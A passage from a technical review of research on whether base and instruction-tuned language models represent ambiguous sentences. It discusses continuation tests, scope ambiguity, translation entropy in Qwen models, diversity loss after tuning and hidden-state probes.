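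People also have default readings. If 99 writers in 100 intended the same reading, the gap in the earlier example would be 4.1 bits after the ambiguous sentence and 4.3 after a clear one, a difference too small to detect in 237 sentences. Wildenburg and colleagues expected defaults to cancel out because they tested both readings, but they used the absolute size of the gap, which a default in either direction makes larger. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) shows that networks learn next-token probabilities less accurately when many different tokens could come next, which is another source of noise.

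Comparing ambiguous and clear sentences can be informative when the scored words are a natural part of the sentence. Timkey and colleagues cite an experiment with pairs such as "The girl fed the lamb was upset" and "The girl who was fed the lamb was upset". GPT-2's surprisal at "was" and the two words after it was about 4 bits higher in the ambiguous version. If the clear version can stand in for the correct reading, the mixture formula puts the weight of that reading at no more than 2⁻⁴, or about 6%. So the difference arises mainly because GPT-2 gives far more weight to the reading that turns out to be wrong.

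### Continuations sampled from each reading

Researchers can avoid unnatural continuations by having the model write them. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, did this with AmbiEnt, a dataset of 1,645 sentence pairs, about 35% of them ambiguous. Linguists rewrote each ambiguous sentence once for every reading. "John and Anna are married", for example, became "John and Anna are both married" and "John and Anna are married to each other". The test had four steps:

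1. Sample 100 one-sentence continuations of a rewrite.
2. Measure how much less probable each continuation is after the original, ambiguous sentence.
3. Average the differences in log-probability, which estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of continuations.
4. Do the same for a distractor, made by replacing a noun in the ambiguous sentence (such as "school" with "library").

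A model passes if the distractor has a larger divergence than every true reading. Random guessing would succeed 32.8% of the time, since most sentences have two true readings and the distractor must have the largest of three divergences.

The two base models, LLaMA 65B and GPT-3 (davinci), passed the test on 68.9% and 75.7% of sentences, respectively. Flan-T5 and InstructGPT, which are both tuned, passed on 81.0% and 71.4%. These figures do not isolate the effect of tuning, because the tuned models' prompts began with an instruction to write a story, while the base models' prompts began with only an opening quotation mark.

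The base models did much better than chance, but the test is lenient. If a model gives a reading weight w, every continuation is at least w times as probable after the ambiguous sentence as it is under that reading. The divergence is therefore at most log₂(1/w), which is 1 bit for a reading with half the weight and 6.6 bits for a reading with only 1%. The distractor's divergence has no such limit, and the distractor usually changes the subject. A model could therefore pass even if it gave one reading very little weight or only kept track of the topic.

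Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the distractors are probably too easy, which would raise models' scores. They also point out that the rewrites tend to be stiffer than the originals, which would lower them. Continuations of a stiff rewrite are more formal, so they look less probable after the casual original even when the meaning fits. The test used only ambiguous sentences, so it cannot show whether models treat them differently from clear ones.

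### Scope ambiguity

*Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models* (Kamath, Schuster and colleagues, 2024) compares ambiguous sentences with unambiguous controls. For example, "Bachi usually meets two professors" can mean that Bachi regularly meets the same two people or that the pair changes. The follow-up "He likes those two professors" fits only the first reading, and "It's a different pair each time" fits only the second. The control is a similar sentence that allows only the first reading, as "Bachi met two professors yesterday" would.

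Let S be the ambiguous sentence, C the control, "same" the follow-up about the same two professors and "vary" the one about different pairs. The score is

α = [log P(vary|S) − log P(same|S)] − [log P(vary|C) − log P(same|C)]

It is positive if the second follow-up becomes relatively more likely when the sentence allows it. Any general preference for one follow-up's wording appears in both brackets and cancels, which removes the main problem with the second DUST experiment.

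Kamath and colleagues first used 29 handwritten items, then expanded the set to 110 with items that GPT-4 drafted and people checked. In both sets they kept only the items for which human ratings of the follow-ups pointed the expected way. The base models scored as follows:

| Base model | Mean α, 29 items | Share positive | Mean α, 110 items | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 52% | 1.38 | 80% |
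| GPT-2 XL | 1.79 | 76% | 2.87 | 86% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.89 | 93% | 3.94 | 88% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.97 | 93% | 4.64 | 88% |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 3.77 | 93% | 4.16 | 85% |

Every result was significant except GPT-2 small's on the first set. With natural logarithms, a score of 4 means that the ratio between the two follow-ups changes by a factor of about 55. The chat-tuned versions of Llama 2 had higher average scores (5.1 to 5.6 on the larger set), but their share of positive scores was no higher, so most of this sensitivity existed before tuning. The base models' scores correlated only moderately with human ratings, at 0.25 to 0.44 on the larger set.

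However, a positive α doesn't show that a model gives weight to both readings. Suppose again that a follow-up is 20 times as probable when it fits. A model that weights the two readings of S equally has an α of 4.3 bits, while one that gives all its weight to the reading about changing pairs has an α of 8.6 bits. The highest score therefore goes to a model that ignores one reading. Kamath and colleagues chose sentences for which people have no strong preference, but a model might still weight one reading more heavily.

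A second control that allowed only changing pairs would fix this. If both readings are open, the balance between the follow-ups after S should lie between the balances after the two controls. DUST already has a specified version for each reading, so the LAVA sentences could be rescored this way, ideally with continuations that are less redundant.

In a separate experiment, Kamath and colleagues tested whether models pick the reading that people prefer, using 153 sentences that each had one strongly favored reading. For example, if every attendee at a conference ate a Big Mac, each presumably had their own, but if every attendee went to a networking event, it was probably the same event. The base models saw the sentence and two interpretations labeled A and B, and completed a statement about which was more likely. Llama 2 70B chose the preferred reading 88% of the time, compared with 90% for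 people. Without the ambiguous sentence, its accuracy fell to 70%, so about 18 points came from the sentence and the rest from the general plausibility of the options. Llama 2 7B scored 58% with the sentence and 67% without it. The larger model could therefore use knowledge of the world to resolve these ambiguities, but the smaller one showed no sign of doing so.

### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

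Liu and colleagues concluded that ambiguity remains a severe challenge for language models, while Kamath and colleagues concluded that several models are sensitive to it. Their continuation results are more similar than these conclusions suggest. Liu and colleagues based their conclusion mostly on two other tests, in which they asked models about ambiguity.

In one of these, the models wrote out the possible readings. Human judges accepted 10% of LLaMA's answers, 2% of GPT-3's and 32% of those from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. In the other, the models judged whether statements such as "This may mean" or "This can only mean", followed by one of the readings, were true. LLaMA scored 55.0%, GPT-3 57.8% and GPT-4 63.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

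LLaMA answered "True" to almost every statement. It was right 96.1% and 92.1% of the time on the two kinds of statement whose answer is "True", but only 11.8% and 19.9% of the time on the two whose answer is "False". Its average accuracy is therefore weak evidence for or against an ability to judge ambiguity.

Kamath and colleagues then gave the true-or-false test to the Llama 2 models, using a sample of their own scope sentences. The base versions scored between 51% and 59%. On the full set of sentences, the same models' continuation probabilities had shifted in the right direction about nine times in ten, so the choice of sentences cannot explain the difference. Part of the explanation is that the base models would usually have written something other than "True" or "False", since they gave the two words a combined probability of only 24% to 43%. But the chat versions gave those words 98%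 or more and still scored between 44% and 58%, so this cannot be the only reason.

DUST contains a similar contrast. Wildenburg and colleagues asked three of the base models which of two sentences, A or B, was more underspecified. Llama 2 7B was right 48% of the time, whereas comparing labeled texts had given 65% accuracy. OPT-13B answered A for 2,105 of the 2,123 pairs. GPT-2 gave neither letter in 789 cases.

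*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) made this distinction for grammar in general. To test subject–verb agreement, for example, a researcher can compare the probabilities of a singular and a plural verb, or ask the model which verb should come next. Kamath and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that asking may underestimate models' linguistic knowledge.

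One possible reason is that a model's answers don't draw on its own probabilities. Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should predict them better than they predict the probabilities of a nearly identical model. Song found no evidence of this, even though prompting the models and measuring their probabilities both gave high accuracy. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) cautions that this is a null result. If it is correct, the paper suggests, a model's explicit judgments may depend on something like factual knowledge, such as knowing a chess opening, rather than on the knowledge it uses to produce sentences. A model's answer about ambiguity, right or wrong, would then be weak evidence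 of whether its probabilities reflect that ambiguity. For ambiguity in particular, *Trick or Neat* (2025) reports that prompting was unreliable while probes of internal states did well.

The gap also appears in somewhat newer models. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?*, studied sentences such as "The engineer attached the engine to the boxcar and sent it", where "it" could be the engine, the boxcar or the train they now form. To test which objects the models treated as candidates, the researchers replaced "it" with "the" and measured the probability of each noun coming next. In Qwen2.5-7B, "train" had an average probability of 0.191 after "attached" sentences and 0.045 after otherwise identical "detached" ones. The more probable of the two parts averaged 0.059 after "attached" and 0.206 after "detached". Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B showed the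 same pattern less strongly. Yet when asked about such pronouns, the models struggled to identify the ambiguity unless the prompt hinted at it.

These figures probably overstate the effect, because the researchers kept only sentences for which the combined object was among the 15 most probable next words after "attached". They are also uncertain evidence about base models, because Aya-Expanse is a tuned model and the names of the other two could refer to either base or tuned versions.

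## Translating ambiguous Chinese sentences before and after tuning

A translator has to choose a reading whenever the target language has no phrase with the same ambiguity. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this to compare base and tuned versions of models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. They had the models translate short Chinese sentences into English many times and measured how much the meaning of the translations varied.

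The mixture argument also applies to translation. Human translators normally see the surrounding text, so the English translations of an ambiguous phrase in a training corpus should reflect each reading roughly as often as writers intended it. A model given only the phrase should assign probability to the translations in the same proportions. Translation is also a more natural task for a base model than judging labels or scoring redundant follow-ups, and it doesn't require listing the readings in advance.

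### The CHA-Gen sentences

Mo and colleagues based their dataset, CHA-Gen, on the linguist Feng Zhiwei's theory that certain sentence structures become ambiguous only when their words meet some condition. In English, for example, "saw the child with a telescope" is ambiguous, but "saw the child with a bag" has only one sensible reading despite having the same sequence of parts of speech, because a bag isn't used for seeing. Feng described 18 such structures in Chinese.

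Language models wrote sentences for each structure. Software then removed those with the wrong parts of speech, and a parser and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 classified the rest as ambiguous or clear. Two annotators reviewed the sentences DeepSeek-R1 marked as ambiguous. This left 2,414 ambiguous and 3,298 clear sentences, averaging about seven characters. Ambiguous sentences that DeepSeek-R1 missed could remain among the clear ones, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

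For the translation test, the researchers paired each ambiguous sentence with a clear one that looked similar. They also used pairs from *CHAmbi* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024), whose sentences come mostly from the internet and average about 19 characters.

### Fifty translations, grouped by meaning

Each model translated each sentence 50 times. The base models continued a short prompt consisting of a translation request, the Chinese sentence, and "English:" followed by an opening quotation mark. The tuned models received the same words in their chat format.

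Mo and colleagues next grouped the translations by meaning, because counting distinct translations would measure variety of wording. The usual method, described in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), groups two outputs together if a classifier finds that each implies the other. Mo and colleagues found that such classifiers missed small differences, such as the one between "Fully enclosed space" and "All enclosed space", so they had GPT-4.1 judge 200,000 pairs of translations and trained a smaller classifier on its answers. A clustering algorithm then used the smaller classifier's judgments to group the translations of each sentence, pooled across all the models.

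If p_i is the share of a model's 50 translations that fall into group i, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

It is zero if all 50 translations mean the same thing and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. These values use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits).

### The owner's cat and the weak

The sentence 保护主人的猫 consists of "protect", "owner", the particle *de* and "cat". *De* attaches a description to the noun after it, but nothing marks where the description starts. If the description is just "owner", the words mean "Protect the owner's cat". If it is "protect owner", they mean "the cat that protects its owner".

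The Qwen2.5-7B base model gave the "protective cat" reading in 40% of its translations and the "owner's cat" reading in 42%. The tuned version gave the "protective cat" reading every time. The table shows the published results for this sentence and four others. Each cell lists the percentages for the two readings, first for the base model and then for the tuned one. The remaining translations had another meaning or were of poor quality.

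| Readings | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat protects its owner / protect the owner's cat | 40/42 → 100/0 | 4/86 → 0/100 | 36/46 → 100/0 | 4/86 → 0/100 |
| A fully sealed package / all the sealed packages | 18/60 → 0/76 | 52/38 → 100/0 | 62/26 → 100/0 | 24/70 → 96/4 |
| The old man gets help / the old man helps | 36/12 → 22/74 | 68/14 → 100/0 | 34/46 → 0/100 | 22/62 → 0/100 |
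| The weak get help / the weak help | 44/14 → 70/4 | 46/4 → 42/0 | 56/14 → 78/6 | 62/10 → 92/8 |
| The weak get protection / the weak protect | 92/0 → 98/0 | 98/0 → 100/0 | 100/0 → 100/0 | 100/0 → 100/0 |

Both 14B base models strongly preferred the owner's cat, so the near-even split over the cat does not hold for all base models. The grammar of the last sentence, 保护的是弱者, allows a reading in which the weak do the protecting, but no base model produced it. With only 50 samples, that reading may be rare rather than absent.

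Mo and colleagues attribute this to people writing about protecting the weak far more often than about the weak protecting anyone, and call it a bias towards dominant interpretations. But the models may be right to be nearly certain, as GPT-2 probably was about "left the party". Telling a bias from an accurate estimate would require knowing how often Chinese writers intend each reading.

The two sentences about helping have the same structure and verb, so comparing them shows how the noun affects a model's translation. The Qwen3 base models produced the helper reading more often for the old man and the recipient reading more often for the weak. The Qwen2.5 base models shifted in the same direction, though only slightly in the 7B model. This is some evidence that the variation in the base models' translations follows the possible readings of the sentence. The noun had an even stronger effect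 on the tuned models. Three of the four usually made the old man the helper and the weak the recipients. So a tuned model can settle on one reading of each sentence, and which reading it settles on can still depend on the words.

Tuning reversed some of the models' preferences. The Qwen3-14B base model favored "all the sealed packages" over "fully sealed" by 70% to 24%, but its tuned version wrote "fully sealed" 96% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B also reversed its preference about the old man. If tuning only sharpened a model's probabilities, the reading that was already ahead would normally stay ahead. The change of prompt format could also have contributed to the reversals.

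These five sentences are case studies that the researchers picked, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

### Entropies for ambiguous and clear sentences

The averages cover the whole of both test sets:

| Model | CHA-Gen, ambiguous | CHA-Gen, clear | Gap | CHAmbi, ambiguous | CHAmbi, clear | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 1.606 | 1.307 | 0.299 | 0.810 | 0.733 | 0.077 |
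| Qwen2.5-7B tuned | 0.440 | 0.380 | 0.060 | 0.231 | 0.186 | 0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-14B base | 1.547 | 1.299 | 0.249 | 0.680 | 0.631 | 0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-14B tuned | 0.361 | 0.295 | 0.067 | 0.167 | 0.152 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-32B base | 1.227 | 0.991 | 0.236 | 0.624 | 0.525 | 0.099 |
| Qwen2.5-32B tuned | 0.313 | 0.248 | 0.065 | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-8B base | 1.318 | 1.071 | 0.247 | 0.639 | 0.549 | 0.090 |
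| Qwen3-8B tuned | 0.414 | 0.311 | 0.103 | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3-14B base | 1.198 | 0.983 | 0.214 | 0.633 | 0.505 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3-14B tuned | 0.310 | 0.242 | 0.068 | 0.155 | 0.103 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-32B tuned | 0.501 | 0.361 | 0.140 | 0.217 | 0.162 | 0.055 |

Every model had higher entropy on the ambiguous sentences in both datasets, and in every matched pair the gap was larger in the base model. Mo and colleagues conclude that base models capture the range of meanings better and that instruction tuning makes models overconfident. (The tuned Qwen models have also had preference training, so the effect may not come from instruction tuning alone. The base models, for their part, saw some instruction data in pretraining.)

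The clear sentences are a reason for caution about using entropy to measure ambiguity. The Qwen2.5-7B base model's average entropy on them was 1.307 nats, equivalent to an even split among 3.7 meanings. Each of these sentences has only one meaning, so nearly all of that spread must come from mistranslations, details that differ between translations, or errors in the grouping. The cat sentence, whose translations split almost evenly between two meanings, has an entropy between 1.04 and 1.43 nats, depending on how the other 18% of translations are grouped. The average clear sentence therefore has about the same entropy as a sentence that the model does interpret in two ways.

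The translations also differed in quality. On CHA-Gen, an automatic quality score averaged 0.653 for the Qwen2.5-7B base model and 0.667 for the tuned model. The best of the 50 translations scored higher for the base model, 0.770 against 0.734, as expected given that its translations varied more. Mo and colleagues consider the differences too small to distort the comparison, but a few bad translations per sentence can add a lot of entropy. Nine bad translations out of 50, each with its own meaning, contribute 0.70 nats, as much as an even split between two readings.

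The two groups of CHA-Gen sentences are not perfectly matched either. Only 856 distinct clear sentences are paired with the 2,414 ambiguous ones, and the 18 structures are not equally common in the two groups. Part of the gap could come from structures that are harder to translate whether or not the sentence is ambiguous.

An English translation can also preserve the ambiguity. One CHA-Gen example means either a small shop for pets or a shop for small pets, and "small pet store" covers both. A model could translate it that way 50 times and have an entropy of zero without having chosen a reading. In CHAmbi, sentences with ambiguous pronouns had higher entropy than their partners less often than sentences in most other categories did. Mo and colleagues similarly attribute this to English pronouns, which can preserve the ambiguity. Sentences with missing information, which this report calls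 underspecified, had higher entropy than their partners least often. A translator can leave the missing part out in English too.

### Absolute and relative gaps

Comparing the gaps directly makes sense only if a difference of 0.1 nats means the same in a model whose entropy is usually above 1 as in one whose entropy is usually below 0.4. Dividing each gap by the entropy for clear sentences gives a relative measure. Mo and colleagues do not report the following percentages, which are calculated from the published averages.

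| Model | CHA-Gen, base | CHA-Gen, tuned | CHAmbi, base | CHAmbi, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.9% | 15.8% | 10.5% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19.2% | 22.6% | 7.8% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.8% | 26.3% | 18.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.0% | 33.1% | 16.4% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.8% | 28.1% | 25.3% | 50.6% |

The relative gap is larger after tuning in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception is Qwen2.5-7B on CHA-Gen, which also has the largest absolute gap in the study. Tuning reduced the entropy for clear sentences by 71% to 80% and the gap by 42% to 80%. It usually removed a larger share of the general variation than of the extra variation that comes with ambiguity.

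Which measure is better depends on what one wants to know. Let M be the meaning group of a translation and R the reading behind it. If each group fits only one reading, then

H(M) = H(R) + H(M|R)

The second term is the variation that remains once the reading is fixed. If a clear sentence has the same amount of that variation, subtracting its entropy leaves H(R), the uncertainty about the reading itself. On this assumption, the absolute gap is the right measure of how much weight a model gives to second readings. A gap of 0.299 nats would result if the translations of 43% of the ambiguous sentences split evenly between two readings and the rest did not split. For the tuned model's gap of 0.060 nats, the figure is 9%. The loss is therefore large, regardless of the relative measure.

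The assumption may be wrong, however. If base models also mistranslate ambiguous sentences more often, those extra errors account for part of their gap, and tuning would shrink the gap by removing them. The tuned models would then have lost less of their uncertainty about which reading is meant than the absolute gaps suggest.

The relative gap measures how much ambiguity stands out from a model's other variation, but it is unstable when its denominator is small. Adding just 0.05 nats of noise to both groups of sentences would lower the tuned Qwen3-14B figure on CHAmbi from 50.6% to 34%. Grouping errors could also favor the tuned models. Base models word their translations in more ways, which gives the classifier more chances to separate two translations that mean the same thing. These errors would raise the base models' entropy on both groups of sentences and lower their relative gap.

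The ten comparisons give reason to doubt that a smaller absolute gap means a less sensitive model, but they don't establish that tuning makes models more sensitive to ambiguity. They aren't independent, since they involve five pairs of models and the same two sets of sentences, and the average on CHA-Gen differs little (22% before tuning and 25% after).

### Pairwise comparisons and ties

Mo and colleagues also counted how often the ambiguous sentence in a pair had the higher entropy. This count tests more directly whether entropy distinguishes the two sentences, and it prevents a few sentences with very high entropy from dominating the result. Unlike the averages, it also compares each ambiguous sentence with its similar-looking partner. The base models did better on this count too, consistently across the categories of CHAmbi.

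But the count puts models with very low entropy at a disadvantage. If just one of 50 translations differs from the rest, the entropy is 0.098 nats, the smallest possible value above zero. The tuned Qwen3-14B averaged 0.103 on CHAmbi's clear sentences. Since some of those sentences must have had much more than one stray translation, many others must have had an entropy of exactly zero. If the ambiguous partner also has zero entropy, the pair is tied and isn't counted as one where the ambiguous sentence has the higher entropy.

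Suppose a tuned model has 60 ties in 100 pairs, and the ambiguous sentence has the higher entropy in 28 of the other 40. Counting ties as failures gives a score of 28%, which looks worse than guessing. Counting each tie as half a success gives 58%, and leaving ties out gives 70%. A base model with 5 ties and 62 successes would score 62%, 64.5% and 65% by the same three methods. The base model is ahead by the first two methods and behind by the third, so which model scores higher depends on how ties are treated.

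The ties still matter, because when a tuned model translates an ambiguous sentence the same way 50 times, its output gives readers no sign of the ambiguity. But a tie doesn't show that the model's probabilities are the same for both sentences, since a rare reading may not turn up in 50 samples. Comparing the probabilities a model gives to fixed translations, one for each reading, would avoid this problem.

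The tuned models did poorly when Mo and colleagues asked them whether a sentence was ambiguous. Always answering "no" would be right for 57.7% of the CHA-Gen sentences, and only 2 of the 12 tuned models they tested did better than that. Some of the same models had higher entropy when they translated the ambiguous sentences, so asking a model and measuring its output gave different results here too.

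### Where the variation goes

The fall in entropy is part of a general effect of tuning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7B version of Olmo 3 through its training stages on 15 tasks, with 16 outputs per prompt. They measured diversity of meaning by the distance between outputs in a sentence-similarity model. The ordinary tuned model kept 34% of the base model's diversity, and a version that reasons before answering kept 38%. Vocabulary variety stayed the same or rose, so the models used different words for the same content.

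Training data affected when the models lost diversity. The reasoning model learned from the outputs of only two other models and lost 62% of the base model's diversity in instruction tuning. The ordinary model started from that instruction-tuned model, but its more varied instruction data restored some of the diversity, leaving the loss at 38%. Preference training then removed another 23 percentage points. Versions tuned only with reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base diversity on average but were considerably less accurate.

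Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among only the correct outputs, to see how much of the loss came from removing wrong answers. On a test of following precise formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics and less than 10% on one set of programming problems. The same distinction matters for the Qwen translations, because losing errors and losing valid readings both lower the entropy. For the cat sentence, the tuned Qwen2.5-7B lost a valid reading along with the stray translations. Repeating the CHA-Gen comparison with only the acceptable translations would show how common it is to lose valid readings.

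Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested whether a more concentrated model is also more accurate, using multiple-choice questions and three pairs of models, including Qwen2.5-7B. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, tuning reduced that model's entropy over the answers from 0.430 to 0.131, where 1 means all options are equally likely. Accuracy was 71.8% before tuning and 71.7% after, while calibration error rose from 4.4% to 21.3%. The tuned model was much more certain but no more accurate, which supports Mo and colleagues' use of the word "overconfident", at least for questions with one right answer.

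Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, give a more favorable account. They sampled 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts on four tasks, using three pairs of base and tuned models, including Qwen3-8B. Tuning lowered the average uncertainty per token in every case. But when they modeled how the diversity of meaning in the outputs depends on that uncertainty, controlling for length, task and model family, the slope was 2.01 for the tuned models and 0.69 for the base models.

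This fits the relative gaps in the Qwen translations. If less of a tuned model's remaining variation is noise, a larger share of it can reflect differences in meaning. At average uncertainty and length, though, tuned models produced a narrower range of meanings overall. Two stories can also differ in meaning without reflecting different readings of the prompt.

### Weights, chat format and early commitment

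The tuned Qwen models differed from the base models in both weights and prompt format, and either difference could have reduced the entropy. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that format affected entropy in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had lower entropy when a text appeared as the assistant's turn in a chat than when the same text appeared as the user's turn or with no chat format. Its entropy was lowest on text it had written. In the base version, format had little effect on entropy and authorship had none.

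They also gave base and tuned models underspecified requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 completions of each. In all eight subject areas, the tuned model produced fewer topics and repeated its most common topic more often. It seemed to settle on a topic before writing anything. When the researchers started its answer with "Haggis is", the text that followed had higher entropy after the request to think of a food than after a request to describe haggis. In the base model, entropy was higher after the request to describe haggis. If a tuned model settles on one reading of an ambiguous sentence in the same way, its 50 translations would all agree even though the sentence has two possible readings.

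The best evidence for the effect of the weights alone comes from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, by Jang, Kim and Lee (2026). They asked models to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and repeated each request 200 times. They scored the results by total variation distance, which is 0 when the answers match the stated probabilities exactly and 1 when the two don't overlap at all.

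Qwen2.5-7B's average distance rose from 0.20 as a base model to 0.54 after tuning. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B also got worse. In OLMo-2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, the distance grew with each stage of tuning, from 0.24 to 0.32, then 0.41, then 0.44. More training alone is not enough to cause this, because Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued pretraining on trillions of additional tokens, scored 0.17. The base models were not accurate samplers either, and all three did badly on both targets that gave five options unequal probabilities.

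Jang and colleagues then added the difference between the tuned and base weights to the base model a fraction at a time, using the same base-style prompt throughout. For Qwen2.5-7B, the distance rose steadily from 0.20 to 0.46. The distance had reached 0.54 with the chat format, so the weights account for about three quarters of that increase. This suggests that the different prompts are not the main reason for the lower entropy in Mo and colleagues' tuned models, although Jang and colleagues explicitly exclude translation from their conclusions.

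### Describing a distribution that a model cannot sample

The same study found that models can often describe a distribution even when they can't sample from it. When the target was 70% A and 30% B, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. When asked to write out the probabilities or a list of sample answers in a single reply, it came very close to the target. Over five targets, its average distance from the target was 0.52 when it gave one answer per call and 0.03 when it described the distribution.

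Since the prompt stated the target, a model could describe it correctly mostly by copying. A second experiment used opinion surveys, where the prompt did not contain the answer. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 descriptions of people and had it answer 100 survey questions as each of them. When they repeated a subset of the person-question pairs 50 times, 57% produced the same answer every time. The combined answers had a distance of 0.46 from the real survey results, compared with 0.22 when GPT-4o estimated the distribution of responses directly. So the model had some knowledge of how opinions were distributed that did not show in its individual answers.

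A tuned model might likewise always translate the cat sentence the same way and still be able to explain both readings. Mo and colleagues give an example close to this. They asked the tuned Qwen3-32B to reason step by step about whether a phrase about damaged machinery was ambiguous. It wrote out both readings, "all the damaged machines" and "completely damaged machines", but called the first more usual and answered that the phrase was not ambiguous. In other cases, the model never mentioned the second reading, or reported an ambiguity that wasn't there.

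The closest equivalent of the survey experiment for ambiguous sentences would be to ask a tuned model what share of readers would take the cat to be the protector, then compare its estimate with its own translations, the base model's translations and Chinese readers' judgments. This would help show whether tuning removes a model's knowledge of the second reading or only keeps it out of the output.

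## Ambiguity in the hidden states of base and tuned models

If a model always translates an ambiguous sentence the same way, its hidden states could show whether it has lost the second reading or still represents it but no longer produces it. However, most published studies of ambiguity in hidden states use tuned models, and many don't clearly show that the signal they found reflects ambiguity.

### Training and testing a linear probe

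To train a probe, a researcher collects sentences labeled as ambiguous or clear, runs each one through the model, and saves a hidden state h from one layer. This can be the hidden state of a single token, often the last, or an average over all the tokens. The probe then computes

p(ambiguous) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training the probe adjusts the weights w and the constant b to raise the probability of the correct labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. The language model itself does not change. The researcher then scores the probe on sentences left out of training, and usually repeats the process at several layers.

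Each hidden state in LLaMA 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe can almost always fit 142 training sentences perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing the probe on new sentences is therefore essential, but a high score on them could still come from sentence length or vocabulary rather than ambiguity.

The probe can also do some of the computation itself. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 when a noun could be a subject, and another is 1 when it could be an object. Clear sentences give (1, 0) or (0, 1), and ambiguous ones give (1, 1). A linear probe can perfectly separate clear sentences from ambiguous ones by checking whether the sum is above 1.5, even if the model never computes that sum. Such a model would represent both readings without having a signal for ambiguity itself. Hanna and Mueller also distinguish representing an ambiguity from recognizing it, and their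 experiments are about representation.

### Features for each parse in two base models

Hanna and Mueller studied Pythia-70m and a larger base model, Gemma-2-2b. They looked for the parts of the computation that determine the next word, rather than training a probe to detect ambiguity.

A single coordinate of a hidden state often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large set (32,768 for each part of Pythia). Each feature is zero on almost all inputs, and people can often tell what it detects by reading the texts that activate it most.

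One of their fragments was "After the politician signed the bill", which has the same structure as the "left the party" sentences. A comma fits the reading with the bill as object, and "was" fits the one with the bill as subject. Let m be the probability of the comma minus the probability of "was". If a feature has activation a, switching it off changes m by an amount whose size is approximately

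a × ∂m/∂a

Hanna and Mueller averaged the slope over several values between a and zero, because the slope at one point can be misleading. They kept the features with the largest effects, 65 for this type of fragment and 155 for the "knew the song" type, and interpreted them by hand.

Most of these features were in the early layers and detected single words. One responded only to "the", which should not affect the parse but did. Several features in the later layers tracked grammar. One was active wherever a subordinate clause could end, another on the subjects of embedded clauses, and a third on objects and nouns after prepositions. As expected, subject features favored "was" and object features favored the comma.

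Hanna and Mueller then changed the features while the model was running. At "bill", they switched off the object features and set the subject features to a high value. They also moved the end-of-clause signal from "bill" back to "signed". Pythia's preference reversed, whereas changing the same number of random features had no effect. The opposite change worked on the "knew the song" fragments. They had found the features from only 24 sentences of each type, but the interventions also worked on nearly 8,000 of each.

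On the ambiguous fragments, more than half of the object features and more than half of the subject features were active on average. At least some fragments must therefore have activated features for both readings at once, because if each fragment had activated features for only one reading, the two averages would add up to at most 100%. This is some of the most direct evidence that a base model can hold two parses at the same time.

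These percentages are weaker evidence that the model registers ambiguity, because they cover only ambiguous fragments and not clear ones such as "After the politician rejected the bill", where "rejected" needs an object. Hanna and Mueller compared the two kinds of fragment with another method, a probe that predicts the grammatical relation between two words. The probe gave moderate probability to both parses of the ambiguous fragments. On clear fragments it generally favored the correct parse, but it usually gave the impossible one some probability too, so some probability on a second parse doesn't by itself show that the model registers ambiguity.

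The selected features also explain only part of the models' behavior. Hanna and Mueller measured how much of the preference remained when only these features were active, with 1 meaning all of it. Pythia scored 0.20 on one type of fragment and 3.48 on the other, while Gemma scored 0.07 and 0.23. Pythia's 3.48 is far too high, probably because the selection missed many features that favor the comma.

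One of the interventions on Gemma was also more destructive than it first appears. For the "knew the song" fragments, it raised the probability of a period from 0.000005 to 0.004 and lowered that of "was" to about one in a billion. This made the period more likely than "was", but more than 99% of the probability was on other words.

Gemma also answered questions about complete garden-path sentences, with 83.3% accuracy on the "knew the song" type and 70.9% on the "left the party" type. But the features it used to answer had almost no overlap with those it used to predict the next word, and changing the grammatical features barely affected accuracy. Many of the most influential features just promoted "Yes" or "No". This could help explain why Ding found no positive relationship between models' answers about garden-path sentences and the text they wrote afterwards.

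### An ambiguity probe on BERT

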